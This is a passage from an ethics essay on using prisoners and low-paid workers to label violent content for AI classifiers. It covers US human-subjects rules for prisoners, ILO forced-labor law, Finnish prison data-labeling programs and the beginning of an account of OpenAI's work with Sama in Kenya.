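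The Commission published its report on prisoners in 1976. Nearly all the prisoners then taking part in studies considered themselves volunteers and wanted the research to continue. The commissioners still concluded that prisons lacked the conditions needed for participation to be sufficiently voluntary.

The commissioners recognized that respect for prisoners might mean letting them volunteer like anyone else. But if people regularly do things that they would avoid in better circumstances, respect might instead mean protecting them from whatever pushes them into it. The Commission preferred the second interpretation because of the deprivation it had found in prisons. It also worried about fairness, even where prisoners consented. Researchers could use prisoners for studies that better-placed people would refuse, and prisoners would then bear the burdens of research for a society that seldom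 gave them a full share of the benefits. The commissioners held this view even though they thought the risks of research might be rather small compared with those of other jobs.

Setting pay was difficult for the same reasons. Pay that was high by prison standards might be an undue inducement, while low pay would let sponsors profit from a captive population. One suggestion was for sponsors to pay the outside rate, with prisoners receiving only the usual prison wage and the difference going into a fund for all inmates. If outside volunteers earned $15 an hour and prison jobs paid 50 cents, $14.50 of each hour's pay would go to the fund. Another suggestion was to hold the difference until the prisoner's release or send it to their family.

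For research that neither studied prisons nor aimed to help the participants, the Commission wanted proof of good conditions in the prison. Its 17 living standards included working toilets, no overcrowding and a single cell for anyone who wanted one. McDermott thinks this ruled out such research in most prisons, if not all.

The Commission's more general *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Advarra's *The Many Faces of “Coercion” and “Undue Influence”* quotes the report's definitions of two kinds of improper pressure. Coercion occurs when one person intentionally presents another with "an overt threat of harm" to get compliance. Undue influence occurs through an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate, or improper reward or other overture".

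Neither definition clearly fits the outsourcing firm's offer to Esther. A review committee can easily apply both, but they depend on a fault in the proposal itself, so they can miss pressure from a person's circumstances. Canada's research policy is slightly broader. According to Silva and colleagues, it defines undue influence as the effect of unequal power on the voluntariness of consent, which can arise when someone in authority recruits participants. A prison officer who politely asks for volunteers might therefore exert undue influence without offering anything.

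### The conditions in Subpart C

In 1978 the US government turned many of the Commission's proposals into a regulation, Subpart C of 45 CFR 46. It adds to the Common Rule, the general US regulation on human-subjects research, and covers prison research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. An institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research, must approve each study. The board must include a prisoner or a suitable representative of prisoners, and most of its other members must have no ties to the prison. To approve a study, the board must make seven findings.

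The study has to be of a permitted kind. Apart from a narrow waiver for some epidemiology, there are four:

- studies of incarceration or criminal behavior, with no more than minimal risk and inconvenience
- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated people, with the same limit on risk
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or drug addiction, after HHS has consulted experts and published a notice
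- research on practices that are meant to improve the participants' own health or well-being and have a reasonable chance of doing so

Minimal risk means the harm that healthy people normally encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. In its guidance, HHS interprets "healthy persons" as people who are not in prison. Prisoners may see stabbings and suicides, so if daily life in prison were the baseline, researchers could defend a distressing study by saying that prison was already worse.

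The board must also find that volunteers who are not prisoners would accept comparable risks. This requirement is meant to keep researchers from using prisoners for studies that no one outside would join. For doubtful cases, the Commission had suggested requiring that people outside prison take part in the same project.

Any advantages of taking part must not be so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The board compares them with the prison's general living conditions, food, medical care and opportunities to earn. A clean bed in a research ward may mean much more to someone who shares an overcrowded cell than to a student, so researchers can offer less in worse prisons. A smaller reward could protect a prisoner's judgment, but, as Millum and Garnett argued about poor volunteers, it doesn't improve the situation that makes the offer hard to refuse.

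Selection must be fair to all prisoners and free from arbitrary interference by the authorities or other inmates. Otherwise an officer could reward informers with places in a well-paid study, or a gang could sell those places. Researchers must normally choose any control group at random from the prisoners who qualify.

Parole boards must not take participation into account, and researchers must tell each prisoner so beforehand. The Stateville study would have failed this condition. A parole board's promise to the researchers isn't enough, because a prisoner who hasn't heard about it and wrongly expects an earlier release is still accepting the risks in exchange for his freedom.

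The board's two remaining findings are that the information is in language the prisoners can understand and that participants will get any follow-up care they need. The plan for care has to allow for the different lengths of their prison sentences, since some will leave prison before the study ends. The institution then certifies the board's findings to HHS, which decides for itself whether the study is of a permitted kind.

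### What the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006

HHS later asked the Institute of Medicine, then the medical branch of the National Academies, to review these rules. *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), the resulting report, released in 2006, found that almost none of the federal agencies that had adopted the Common Rule had also adopted the extra protections for prisoners. A drug company using its own money could still test its products in prisons where state law allowed it. Nobody knew how much research was taking place in prisons. An advisory subcommittee to HHS had looked for an accessible register in 2005 and found none.

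The Institute proposed that the rules cover all research on prisoners, whoever paid for it, and that the definition of "prisoner" include people whose liberty the criminal justice system restricts in other ways, such as those on parole or probation. Under HHS's current guidance, someone a court has confined to a drug-treatment center instead of prison counts as a prisoner, but a parolee living at home generally does not. Neither definition was written for the other captive workers in AI labeling, such as a migrant whose employer holds her passport or a student on a compulsory placement.

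The most disputed proposal was to replace the list of permitted kinds of study with a board's judgment of whether each study offered prisoners enough benefit to justify its risks. The Institute also recommended that researchers design studies with prisoners and prison staff, and that the research be monitored more closely once it had begun.

By 2013 HHS had adopted none of this. McDermott attributes the delay to opposition from critics who expected the proposals to restrict research further and from others who feared a return to unethical experiments. A revision of the Common Rule that took effect in 2018 made one small change. Studies that are exempt from most of the requirements may now include prisoners, but only incidentally, as part of a broader group being studied (NIH, *Research Involving Prisoners*). HHS updated Subpart C to match in October 2024. The Federal Register notice, *Department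 of Health and Human Services Policy for the Protection of Human* (2024), describes the update as containing "no substantive amendments". In a July 2026 newsletter, HHS reminded researchers of the same seven findings and the same permitted kinds of study.

### Whether the rules overprotect prisoners

Some prisoners who wanted to take part in studies have objected to such protection. They sued when the Food and Drug Administration tried to introduce essentially the same restrictions for the research it regulates. In 1978 the philosopher Carl Cohen (not G. A. Cohen) defended their side, arguing that most prisoners are competent adults who can decide rationally whether to join a study.

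In *Against Risk-Benefit Review of Prisoner Research* (2010), Chwang accepts the Institute of Medicine's criticism of the permitted categories of prisoner research but rejects its plan to replace them with a stricter test of risks and benefits. The Institute modeled that test on the rules for children, but most prisoners can judge their own interests and, unlike children, don't need someone else to do it for them.

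Chwang then considers whether prison makes consent impossible in some other way. He argues that living in a coercive place does not make every choice coerced, since a prisoner still chooses freely which side to sleep on and which library book to read. He also thinks that having few options does not invalidate prisoners' consent to a study any more than it invalidates their consent to surgery. The chance to join a study gives them one more option.

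Chwang also argues that a limit on risk is the wrong remedy for coercion. Suppose officers threaten to move a prisoner to a worse cell unless he joins a study of a mild skin cream. The study is unethical no matter how safe the cream is. The solution is to stop the threat, and the Common Rule already forbids coercion in all research. If no one threatens the prisoner but he believes he will be punished for refusing, his consent is still invalid because he has misunderstood something essential. In that case, Chwang would correct the misunderstanding and monitor recruitment more closely.

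Chwang is right that low risk cannot turn forced participation into consent. But a review board can assess a study's risk far more easily than it can find out whether an officer privately pressured a prisoner to join, and a cap on risk at least limits the harm from any coercion the board misses. Chwang replies that coercion can escape notice outside prison too, and that the general rules already require reasonable risks for everyone. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether undetected pressure is more common in prisons. The Institute's committee met prisoners who said they would feel free to refuse, which counts against the idea that all prisoners feel compelled. However, the committee visited only one prison and one prison medical facility. Surveys of prisoners who joined studies provide better evidence.

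There are historical reasons for some caution. According to the National Academies report, inmates in the 1970s often joined studies in the hope of better living conditions or parole. Silva and colleagues add that prisoners may take greater risks if they think a study is their only chance of seeing a doctor. But these authors also warn against overprotection. Canada's federal prison service forbids any reward for taking part in research, so a prisoner may get nothing for an interview that a free person would be paid for.

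Cohen and Chwang's appeal to competent adults does less to answer the Commission's argument about fairness. Even if each of a hundred prisoners validly consented to an unpleasant study, it could still be unfair that researchers recruited in a prison because people elsewhere wanted more money. This argument supports equal pay and recruitment both inside and outside prison, but not excluding prisoners from work that free people do on the same terms. The Commission itself said that prisoners should not lose the opportunity if prisons became less coercive.

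McDermott questions why the rules single out prisoners. She describes patients with a fatal cancer who asked surgeons for a barely tested procedure, and doubts that anyone so desperate could give truly voluntary consent. In a study she cites, members of review boards read about imaginary research participants. When the illness was mild, they judged psychiatric patients more vulnerable to coercion than medical patients, but when it was severe, they judged the two groups equally vulnerable. The study measured reviewers' beliefs rather than patients' experiences, but it suggests that reviewers consider how much is at stake for a person as well as where the person lives. By that reasoning, they would be concerned about very poor people too.

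### When a labeler counts as a human subject

These protections apply only to research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person "about whom" an investigator obtains information, for instance by interacting with the person, and then uses or analyzes it. Whether the rule covers labelers therefore depends largely on whether the information is about them.

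In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2023), Kaushik, Lipton and London apply this definition to people who do small online tasks for AI researchers. They distinguish information about a worker from information that merely comes from a worker. If a labeler marks "run" as a verb and the researchers use the label to train a grammar model, the information is about the word. In one study, researchers asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, recorded the workers' ages and genders, and analyzed how these related to deception. That information was about the workers, so they were human subjects.

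The same kind of task can count as staff work or as human-subjects research. Kaushik and an earlier team paid people 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and offered some of them another 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. If the team had only wanted questions for training, the writers would have been extra staff. But the researchers also compared the two groups to see how the setup changed people's behavior, which made the writers human subjects.

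Kaushik and colleagues support the distinction by comparing hired labelers with researchers, who often label small datasets themselves. Nobody thinks these researchers are experimenting on themselves, so a hired labeler who does the same task should not count as a human subject either. Otherwise, everyone who supplies information for a study would be a human subject, including a laboratory assistant who reads a thermometer.

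By this test, the person who ticks "violence" on the strangling message from the first section is not a human subject, because the label is about the message. The case is less clear when a labeler chooses the more decent of two chatbot replies. The choice reveals something about the labeler's values, and a developer may want it for that reason. But if the developer uses it only to score replies, a board could treat it as information about a product. Whittier College's review board says that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University's board defines such research much more broadly, so interacting with people and publishing the resulting data can be enough. The same labeling project might therefore need review at one university and not at another.

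Shmueli and colleagues, whose earlier paper Kaushik's team discusses, favored the wider view and suggested treating all such workers as human subjects. Of the 703 papers they found that used crowdworkers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14, about 2%, mentioned that a review board had approved the work or declared it exempt. Many of the other 689 probably involved no human subjects on the narrower test, and some may have had approval that went unreported, so they didn't necessarily break the rules. But Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers bound by the Common Rule cannot declare their own human-subjects research exempt, since a board has to confirm it.

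The narrower test also creates a loophole. Suppose a university team pays labelers to rate hateful messages, trains a classifier, and publishes the ratings with a code number in place of each labeler's name. A second team downloads the file and studies which labelers became more lenient as the day went on. The first team analyzed nothing about the labelers, and the second never dealt with them and cannot identify them, so possibly neither team needs ethics review, although a single team doing both would have needed it. Something similar has happened with question-and-answer datasets. Their creators published them with anonymous worker codes, and another group later trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

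A single team could also avoid review by splitting its project into two proposals, one to collect the data and one to analyze the anonymous version. The labelers would read the same messages for the same pay, but no board would consider whether the team had treated them well. Anonymity protects them from later embarrassment but not from the distress of reading the messages. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that research on private information that cannot identify anyone remains outside the Common Rule.

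Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition of a human subject, so that publishing data about workers would count as well as analyzing it. Since this would not cover a team that kept its data private, they also want boards to review related studies together. That would be difficult in AI research, where researchers often think of their questions after collecting the data. They give the example of a project in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The dataset sorted offensive language into types, so later researchers could have used it to study which workers were best at being offensive.

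Kaushik and colleagues disagree with Shmueli's group mostly about which institution should protect labelers. They agree that work can harm people who are not research subjects, but they would deal with this through employment law and workplace safety. Their reading fits the wording of the Common Rule better, but it has an odd result for harmful content. A federally funded university may not have to ask a review board before paying 5,000 people to read death threats to train a classifier, even though a board would have to consider the distress of 50 people paid to read the same threats in a study of how reading them affects people.

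These rules are even less likely to cover most commercial labeling. The Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal research money or have agreed to follow it. A company that trains a safety classifier for its own product may also not be trying to produce generalizable knowledge. Under US research rules, Esther's employer could therefore hire her without any ethics committee seeing the messages, the warning or the pay.

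### A labeling task in a prison

Suppose a university team with an HHS grant wants 60 prisoners to spend three months labeling messages that describe killings and rapes. The labels will train a safety classifier. The team also plans to compare the prisoners' labels with those of free labelers, to find out whether imprisonment changes what people regard as a threat. This comparison makes the prisoners human subjects, so Subpart C applies. They will earn $6 an hour, while the prison kitchen pays 60 cents. Officers will nominate the participants, and everyone who finishes will get a certificate to show the parole board.

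The certificate breaks the condition on parole. The team could drop it, get the parole board's assurance that participation won't count, and tell the prisoners about that assurance. Letting officers choose participants also breaks a condition, but a lottery among all qualified applicants would probably fix this. Clear instructions with real examples, in every language the prisoners need, would meet the condition on information. The team would also have to pay for follow-up counseling both in prison and after release, because someone released in the sixth week might start having nightmares in the tenth.

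The pay is harder to judge. Paying $6, ten times the kitchen wage, might be an undue inducement. The board could more easily approve the kitchen wage of 60 cents, but the team would then get its labels for a tenth of the price. Paying $6 and holding most of it until release, as the Commission suggested, would prevent that saving, though the promise of a large sum could still be very tempting.

The team could cite the free people who already do this work as evidence that free volunteers accept its risks, but many of them may be as poor as Esther. The condition is met if people outside prison would accept the risks, whatever their reasons, so a risk could seem acceptable for prisoners because people outside are hungry enough to take it. A more convincing test would be to offer the same task, on the same terms, to people who could comfortably refuse it.

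Even with all these changes, the study would probably not fit any category of research the rules permit with prisoners. Comparing the labels might count as research on the effects of incarceration, but such research must involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience, and healthy people outside prison do not ordinarily spend three months reading about rape. The project does not study a condition that particularly affects prisoners, and its purpose is to protect users of a chatbot, not to improve the labelers' well-being. The team might get approval for one afternoon of sorting mild insults, but those labels would do little to help a safety classifier recognize death threats.

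A company could avoid the whole review by paying for the work with its own money and studying only the messages. Unless labor law or the prison's rules prevented it, the same 60 prisoners could then read the same descriptions for three months at 60 cents an hour, officers could choose who took part, and participants could receive certificates for the parole board.

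## Prison labor law and the Finnish prisons where inmates label data

Labor law might stop a company from buying labels from a prison even if research-ethics rules don't. But it protects prisoners less than other workers, because the main treaties against forced labor and the US Constitution make exceptions for them. Two Finnish companies have had prisoners label data for AI. The texts were about company takeovers and building permits rather than killings and rapes, but the two programs show how a prison can offer such work and how much choice the prisoners have.

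### Forced labor and the prison exception

The International Labour Organization's (ILO) 1930 Forced Labour Convention (No. 29) defines forced labor as work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. It exempts work that follows from a court conviction, but a public authority must supervise and control that work, and the prisoner must not be hired out to a private person, company or association, or placed at their disposal.

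Jarman and Heard (2023), in *Labouring behind bars*, explain that the convention was partly meant to stop private farms and factories from hiring convicts. In the segregated American South, white juries convicted Black workers of offenses such as vagrancy, and employers' demand for cheap labor sometimes drove the conviction rate. But colonial governments in 1930 were still forcing people to build roads, and the convention let states keep using convict labor themselves. Jarman and Heard call this a double standard because it allows states to exploit prisoners for the public good but doesn't allow exploitation for private profit.

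Two labeling jobs can therefore differ in legal status even when the material is identical and equally distressing. Suppose a prison service wants a classifier that flags threats in prisoners' mail. It could order convicted prisoners to label thousands of threatening letters under its own officers' supervision, and this would not count as forced labor. If it hired the same prisoners out to an AI company to label the same letters, it would break the convention unless they had volunteered.

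### When a private company receives the work

An ILO committee of experts monitors how governments apply the convention. Its survey *Eradication of forced labour* (2007) interprets the limits on private companies strictly. The limits apply both inside and outside prison workshops, even if the state supervises the work. It is also not enough for officials to inspect a privately run workshop from time to time.

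Companies may still employ prisoners who volunteer, because voluntary work is not forced labor. But it is hard to tell whether a prisoner has volunteered. The committee describes prison labor as "captive labour in the full sense of the term", because a prisoner can only get work on terms that the prison sets. It therefore requires the prisoner's formal consent, free of the threat of any penalty, including the loss of a right or privilege. Since a prisoner may still sign a form to avoid losing a privilege, the committee also looks at the working conditions, and it treats conditions close to those of free employment as the most reliable sign that the work is voluntary.

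This second test is useful because an inspector can check a payslip more easily than find out what an officer said to a prisoner. A prison that offers nearly normal wages and accident insurance is also less likely to need threats to get prisoners to work. The test is still indirect, since a prison could threaten prisoners it pays well, and some prisoners might like the job despite low pay. The committee doesn't require conditions identical to those of the free market, but according to Jarman and Heard, wages, social security and safety must not fall so far below them that the work becomes exploitative.

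Jarman and Heard add that the consent requirement is meant to exclude prisoners who work merely because it is better than staying in a cell. This resembles Olsaretti's view that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Many prison jobs would fail such a demanding test. A prison could come closer to passing it by giving more time out of their cells to prisoners who don't work.

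By 2007 national practice varied widely. France had stopped compelling convicted prisoners to work in 1987. Chile and Colombia required private employers to pay prisoners at least the minimum wage. In Germany, prisoners in private workshops inside state prisons had to work without their consent, because the legislature had suspended the consent requirement in 1981 and never restored it. The committee was particularly concerned about private prisons in the United Kingdom, where the director who wanted prisoners to work also had legal custody of them. It thought it would be very difficult to keep a refusal to work from affecting a prisoner's treatment or chances of early release.

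### The Thirteenth Amendment and the Mandela Rules

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime" after a conviction. Unlike the ILO convention, it sets no limit on work for private companies. The United States has not ratified Convention No. 29, so the committee's tests do not bind it. Some US states have gone further than the federal Constitution, starting with Colorado, whose voters removed a similar exception from the state constitution in 2018.

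The UN General Assembly adopted the Mandela Rules in 2015 as minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners. They are not binding, but they cover the work itself in more detail. They forbid work of an "afflictive nature", meaning work that inflicts suffering. They also call for the same safety precautions as outside prison, some choice of work, and fair pay, and state that prisons must not put profit before prisoners' interests. The Council of Europe's *Statement of interpretation on Article 1§2* calls for proper regulation of prisoners' pay, hours and social protection, particularly when they work for outside employers.

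The table compares the main rules. Most of them cover who has to work and for whom, and contain little about the work's psychological effects.

| Rule | Who may have to work | Work for private companies | Limits that could cover harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention No. 29 | People convicted by a court | Only if the prisoner volunteers | None specific, though safety matters in judging private work |
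| European Convention on Human Rights | People in lawful detention, including before trial | No specific limit | Ban on inhuman or degrading treatment |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | People detained under a lawful court order, including before trial | No specific limit | Ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment |
| American Convention on Human Rights | People imprisoned by a sentence or formal judicial decision | Forbids placing prisoners at private companies' disposal | Work must not harm dignity or physical or intellectual capacity |
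| US Thirteenth Amendment | People convicted of a crime | No limit | None |
| Mandela Rules (not binding) | Nobody awaiting trial; for sentenced prisoners, left to national law | Company pays the prison full normal wages | No afflictive work |

Of the binding rules, the American Convention's clause on dignity and capacity fits harmful-content labeling best. A prisoner who could no longer sleep or concentrate after months of reading violent messages might have a claim under that clause. Brazil has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

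### How prisons compel work

Prisons rarely need physical force to make people work, because they can punish refusal in other ways. The ACLU's *Captive Labor*, published in 2022 with the University of Chicago Law School, combined surveys and interviews of incarcerated workers with government data and a review of prison policies. It found that roughly 800,000 people, or 65% of those in US state and federal prisons, worked. Of the workers surveyed, 76% reported facing punishment if they declined to work or were unable to. The punishments included solitary confinement, the loss of family visits and the denial of sentence reductions.

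The 76% figure is based on the surveyed workers' reports, so the share among all 800,000 could be higher or lower. It also doesn't show how often prisons carried out such punishments. But prisoners may comply with a threat that nobody carries out, and the ILO committee would count the loss of a family visit as a penalty. For these workers, a signed agreement to label data would be poor evidence of consent.

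In *Coerced* (2020), the sociologist Erin Hatton calls this kind of pressure "status coercion". Hatton compares prisoners with college athletes, graduate students and welfare recipients who must work for their benefits. An ordinary employer can fire a worker, but the people in charge of these groups can also take away rights and privileges that depend on a person's status. A warden can delay a prisoner's release, and a professor can hold up a student's degree. The idea also applies to an intern who is not imprisoned but whose school will not grant a diploma without a placement.

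US courts have often denied prisoners the federal minimum wage because they regard the relationship between prisoner and prison as penal rather than economic. Noah Zatz, a law professor, challenges this distinction in *Working at the Boundaries of Markets* (2008), arguing that work can be economic even when it takes place inside an institution with other purposes. A prisoner who sorts threatening messages for an AI company produces something the company would otherwise buy from a labeler outside prison, whether or not the job is also part of a sentence. Employee status could raise the prisoner's pay, but it would not make the work voluntary, since a prison could pay the minimum wage and still punish refusal with solitary confinement.

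Prisoners may criticize their pay without concluding that anyone has wronged them. *(Doing) Time Is Money* (Pandeli and Longman, 2024) draws on ten months Pandeli spent in a private men's prison in the UK, starting in 2011. Pandeli joined in the work, talked with prisoners and staff, and interviewed 40 prisoners. In the workshops, men packed books, repackaged car parts and recycled computer parts for outside companies. They earned at most £30 a week for essentially full-time hours. One man earned £15 a week and believed the prison charged £43 for each pallet of finished work.

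Many of the men called this "slave labour", but they often added that they had no right to complain because being in prison was their own fault. Several admired the companies for finding such cheap workers and said they would have done the same. Pandeli and Longman conclude that prison work reinforces beliefs that lead prisoners to accept their own exploitation.

The study covers one prison and has no comparison group outside, so it can't show how much prison work contributed to these beliefs. Pandeli also carried keys to most of the building, which may have made some men more careful about what they said. Still, the interviews show that a lack of protest is weak evidence of consent, because someone who sees unpleasant work as deserved punishment may never ask whether he is allowed to refuse it.

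### Prisoners who value work

The men in this prison also had reasons to go to the workshop, since they wanted the money and most preferred working to being stuck in a cell. The ILO committee quotes a 1932 ILO memorandum on prison labor that described useful work as "a beneficial distraction for the prisoner" and called for a right to it. Banning companies from prisons might protect some people from exploitation but leave others with nothing to do all day.

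There may also be too few jobs, though the figures are hard to interpret. Federal auditors examined the records of 98,254 people in US federal prisons on December 31, 2024. According to BOP Reform's *Who is waiting for a prison work assignment?* (2026), the records listed 22,085 of them, about 22%, as some version of "idle" or "unassigned". This figure doesn't measure how many people were waiting for a job, because prison staff used more than 300 variations of these codes and the records don't show who was able to work or had asked to. The auditors looked at five files marked unassigned and could find an allowable reason for only one person to be off work.

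A prison can force inmates to work and still have too few of the jobs they want. Officers might punish one man for refusing to clean toilets while another waits months for a job in the library. This shortage can increase the pressure, because a prisoner who complains about a relatively good job may lose it to someone else. If labeling violent messages paid better than cleaning, prisoners might compete for it and still be afraid to stop.

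### Vainu's program in Helsinki and Turku

Vainu, a Finnish company that sells business data to sales teams, needed people to label Finnish texts to train a model, for instance by marking whether "Nokia" in an article meant the company, the town or a phone. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein (2022), in *Prisoners Training AI*, explain that too few Finnish speakers worked on the usual online platforms, partly because Finland's welfare benefits make such low-paid work unattractive. Tuomas Rasila, one of Vainu's founders, therefore approached the prison service, which was looking for new kinds of work for inmates. Companies had been sending fewer jobs to prisons because labor abroad was cheaper.

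The program began in March 2019. *Prisoners involved in the development of artificial intelligence* (Rahkila, 2019), a presentation by a prison service specialist, describes ten workstations in two closed prisons. Prisoners read texts on a laptop and marked companies in green, places in yellow, people in red and job titles in violet. The correct label depended on context, so if an article reported that the city of Helsinki was hiring summer workers, they had to mark the city as an organization, not a place. They also answered questions such as whether an article was about a company takeover, and several prisoners answered the same question to make the data more reliable.

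Over 15 months, a few dozen prisoners labeled data. Prison officials first introduced the work in a women's ward of a mostly male prison. They also thought it suited young prisoners and people in isolation, who often couldn't join group workshops such as woodwork and metalwork. Other prison jobs included packing screws and folding socks. Officials valued labeling because it required reading and concentration, which many prisoners found difficult.

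Prison staff told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein about a woman who had never used a computer before. She enjoyed the news articles and liked being able to say that she had helped create AI. The researchers had planned to interview prisoners, but the prisons closed to visitors during the pandemic, so they relied instead on documents and interviews with officials and company representatives. They point out that it was largely staff who held hopes for the program, on the prisoners' behalf.

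Vainu paid the prison service by the task, at rates similar to those on online labeling platforms. The prisoners received a daily allowance of €4.62, the higher of two rates set by law. They usually worked no more than a few hours and had no quota. Vainu's representatives found that the prisoners' labels were better than those they usually got from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. This was only the company's impression, and the work required judgments about facts rather than values, but it is some evidence that confinement does not always make labels worse.

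In the summer of 2020, a new management team at Vainu ended the program because it was not part of the company's core business. The prison service tried to persuade them to continue. It had planned to expand the program to other wards, but those plans depended on Vainu, which could leave at any time.

### Metroc's pilot in four prisons

Metroc, which sells data on construction projects, revived the idea in April 2022. In *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in the Helsinki, Hämeenlinna, Sukeva and Turku prisons. Prisoners first learned the basics of the construction industry, then read documents and answered questions such as whether a text included an approved building permit or whether a project had chosen its contractor.

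A year later, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland described the pilot as a success in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*. It reported that eleven women had taken part at Hämeenlinna and that some prisoners had gone on to take an online course on AI. For the new study, university researchers planned to observe the work, interview the staff who supervised it and talk with the prisoners, partly to find out how the project benefited each party.

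McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages* reports that Metroc's labelers earned €1.54 an hour. That figure probably comes from dividing the daily allowance of €4.62 by the usual session length of about three hours, both given in Min's Euronews report, *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*. Prisoners received the same allowance for other work, so labeling data did not lower their pay. But Metroc got Finnish-speaking labelers who would have been costly to hire outside prison.

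An inmate whom Min calls Robin chose the work partly out of curiosity about AI and partly for the money. Robin found it boring and would have preferred physical work, but had learned what AI was and gained "some rhythm" in everyday life. Min didn't speak to Robin directly; the prison service relayed the questions and translated the answers. Prisoners with more serious complaints might not have shared them through officials. Satu Rahkila, who coordinated the program for the prison service, told Min that most prisoners who tried the work wanted to continue, though it did not suit everyone.

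The program was planned for one year but was still running when Min wrote, about two years after it began. Min's account doesn't establish whether it still runs in late 2026. Its size was limited because Finland has only about 3,000 prisoners and the prison service saw the work as rehabilitation. Metroc's own staff, including its founder, also labeled data.

### How freely the Finnish prisoners could choose

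People in Finland's closed prisons are expected to take part in some activity, but they can choose among work, courses, training and rehabilitation programs, so a prisoner who dislikes labeling can decline it. They have more freedom than a US prisoner who must accept whatever job an officer assigns. But some of the prisoners whom officials most wanted to reach had fewer options. Someone who cannot join a workshop for safety reasons may have few alternatives to labeling on a laptop in a closed ward.

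The ILO's tests are relevant because private companies received the labels. The arrangement resembles an older system that the committee describes, in which a contractor supplied materials and tools, paid by the day or by the piece, and kept everything the prisoners made. The contractor's agents also directed that work, whereas Finnish prison staff supervised the labeling. If the companies' role still means that the prison placed prisoners at their disposal, the work complied with the convention only if the prisoners volunteered.

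The choice of activities is good evidence that the inmates consented, but the pay is not. They earned €1.54 an hour, a small fraction of normal Finnish wages. Pia Puolakka of the prison service defended the pay to Min by pointing out that prisoners don't pay for housing or food. That explains why prisoners might need less money, but a company doesn't ordinarily pay a free worker less because someone else covers the worker's rent. By the ILO's standard, the Finnish program looks stronger on consent than on conditions of employment.

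### Whether prison rules would keep harmful content out

In a *Wired* article about the Finnish prisons, a Human Rights Watch researcher warned that they could set a precedent. The researcher accepted that the texts were uncontroversial, but asked what would stop companies from sending "traumatic and unsavory content" to prisons if they saw an untapped supply of labor. In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi replied that existing rules would stop them, just as the same kind of rules prevent companies from making prisoners handle toxic materials with their bare hands or take part in harmful medical experiments. A technology company has to adapt to a Finnish prison rather than change it.

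Some evidence supports this reply. Before approving labeling work, Finnish officials considered whether it was safe, how it would affect society and what moral values it involved. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that having prisoners go through violent and pornographic material would be "unthinkable". The prison service also had little reason to accept such work, since it wanted to prepare people for release rather than produce as much data as possible.

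But the Finnish programs were not a hard test of these rules, because their material was benign. Published accounts describe no prisoner labeling violent, sexual or hateful content. A company that wanted a classifier for Finnish hate speech would face the same shortage of Finnish speakers that led Vainu to the prisons. If it also turned to the prisons, officials would have to refuse work for which there was real demand.

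Vainu's laptops could reach only approved web addresses and stored nothing when switched off. These limits kept prisoners off the rest of the internet but would not keep out harmful texts, because the company chose what to send through the approved address. To block such texts, someone in the prison would have to agree with the company in advance on which kinds of text were allowed and check samples of what arrived.

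Lehtiniemi's examples are less reassuring in countries with weaker rules. American researchers experimented on prisoners for decades before the government restricted the practice, and the restrictions in Subpart C usually would not cover commercial labeling. The ACLU found that US prisoners often do dangerous work without adequate training, equipment or safety guarantees. A prison that fails to protect workers from obvious physical dangers is unlikely to notice when the messages they label give them nightmares.

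Suppose an AI company pays a US prison $3 for each hour a prisoner spends labeling violent messages. The prison keeps $2.50 and gives the prisoner 50 cents. Prisoners who refuse lose credit toward early release, and they cannot choose a course or another job instead. The officials responsible for rejecting such content have a financial reason to accept it. The Thirteenth Amendment does not forbid this arrangement. Lehtiniemi's reply would fail in such a prison because it depends on officials who put rehabilitation first and on prisoners who have alternatives.

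Adopting the ILO's standard would remove the penalty for refusing and raise the pay, but inmates might still be given harmful content to label. The standard compares prison work with similar work outside, where many labelers read violent material for low wages and with little psychological support. A prison could match those conditions and still harm inmates. A rule against afflictive work, like the one in the Mandela Rules, would address the content directly if someone independent of the prison enforced it. Oğuz Alyanak, who studies working conditions for the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork project, could not comment on the Finnish program in particular but warned Min that problems at work may not easily come to public attention in a strictly regulated environment.

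## Testimony and court cases from poor, displaced and migrant workers

The Finnish prisoners labeled harmless texts, while workers in Nairobi who were free to quit labeled descriptions of child abuse and torture for OpenAI. Some of the Nairobi workers later described the work to journalists and in a petition to the Kenyan government. Other workers there have sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over similar material. These workers' accounts are the most direct evidence of what people knew when they took such jobs and what kept them there.

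### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed labelers in Kenya and Uganda and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. Perrigo (2023) investigated this work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. In late 2021 the companies signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject.

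From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of pieces of text. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and incest in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the workers' labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which later became part of ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such content from training data.

The workers and the two companies disagreed about much of what happened in the office:

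| Point in dispute | Workers' accounts and internal documents | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70. OpenAI: it set no productivity targets |
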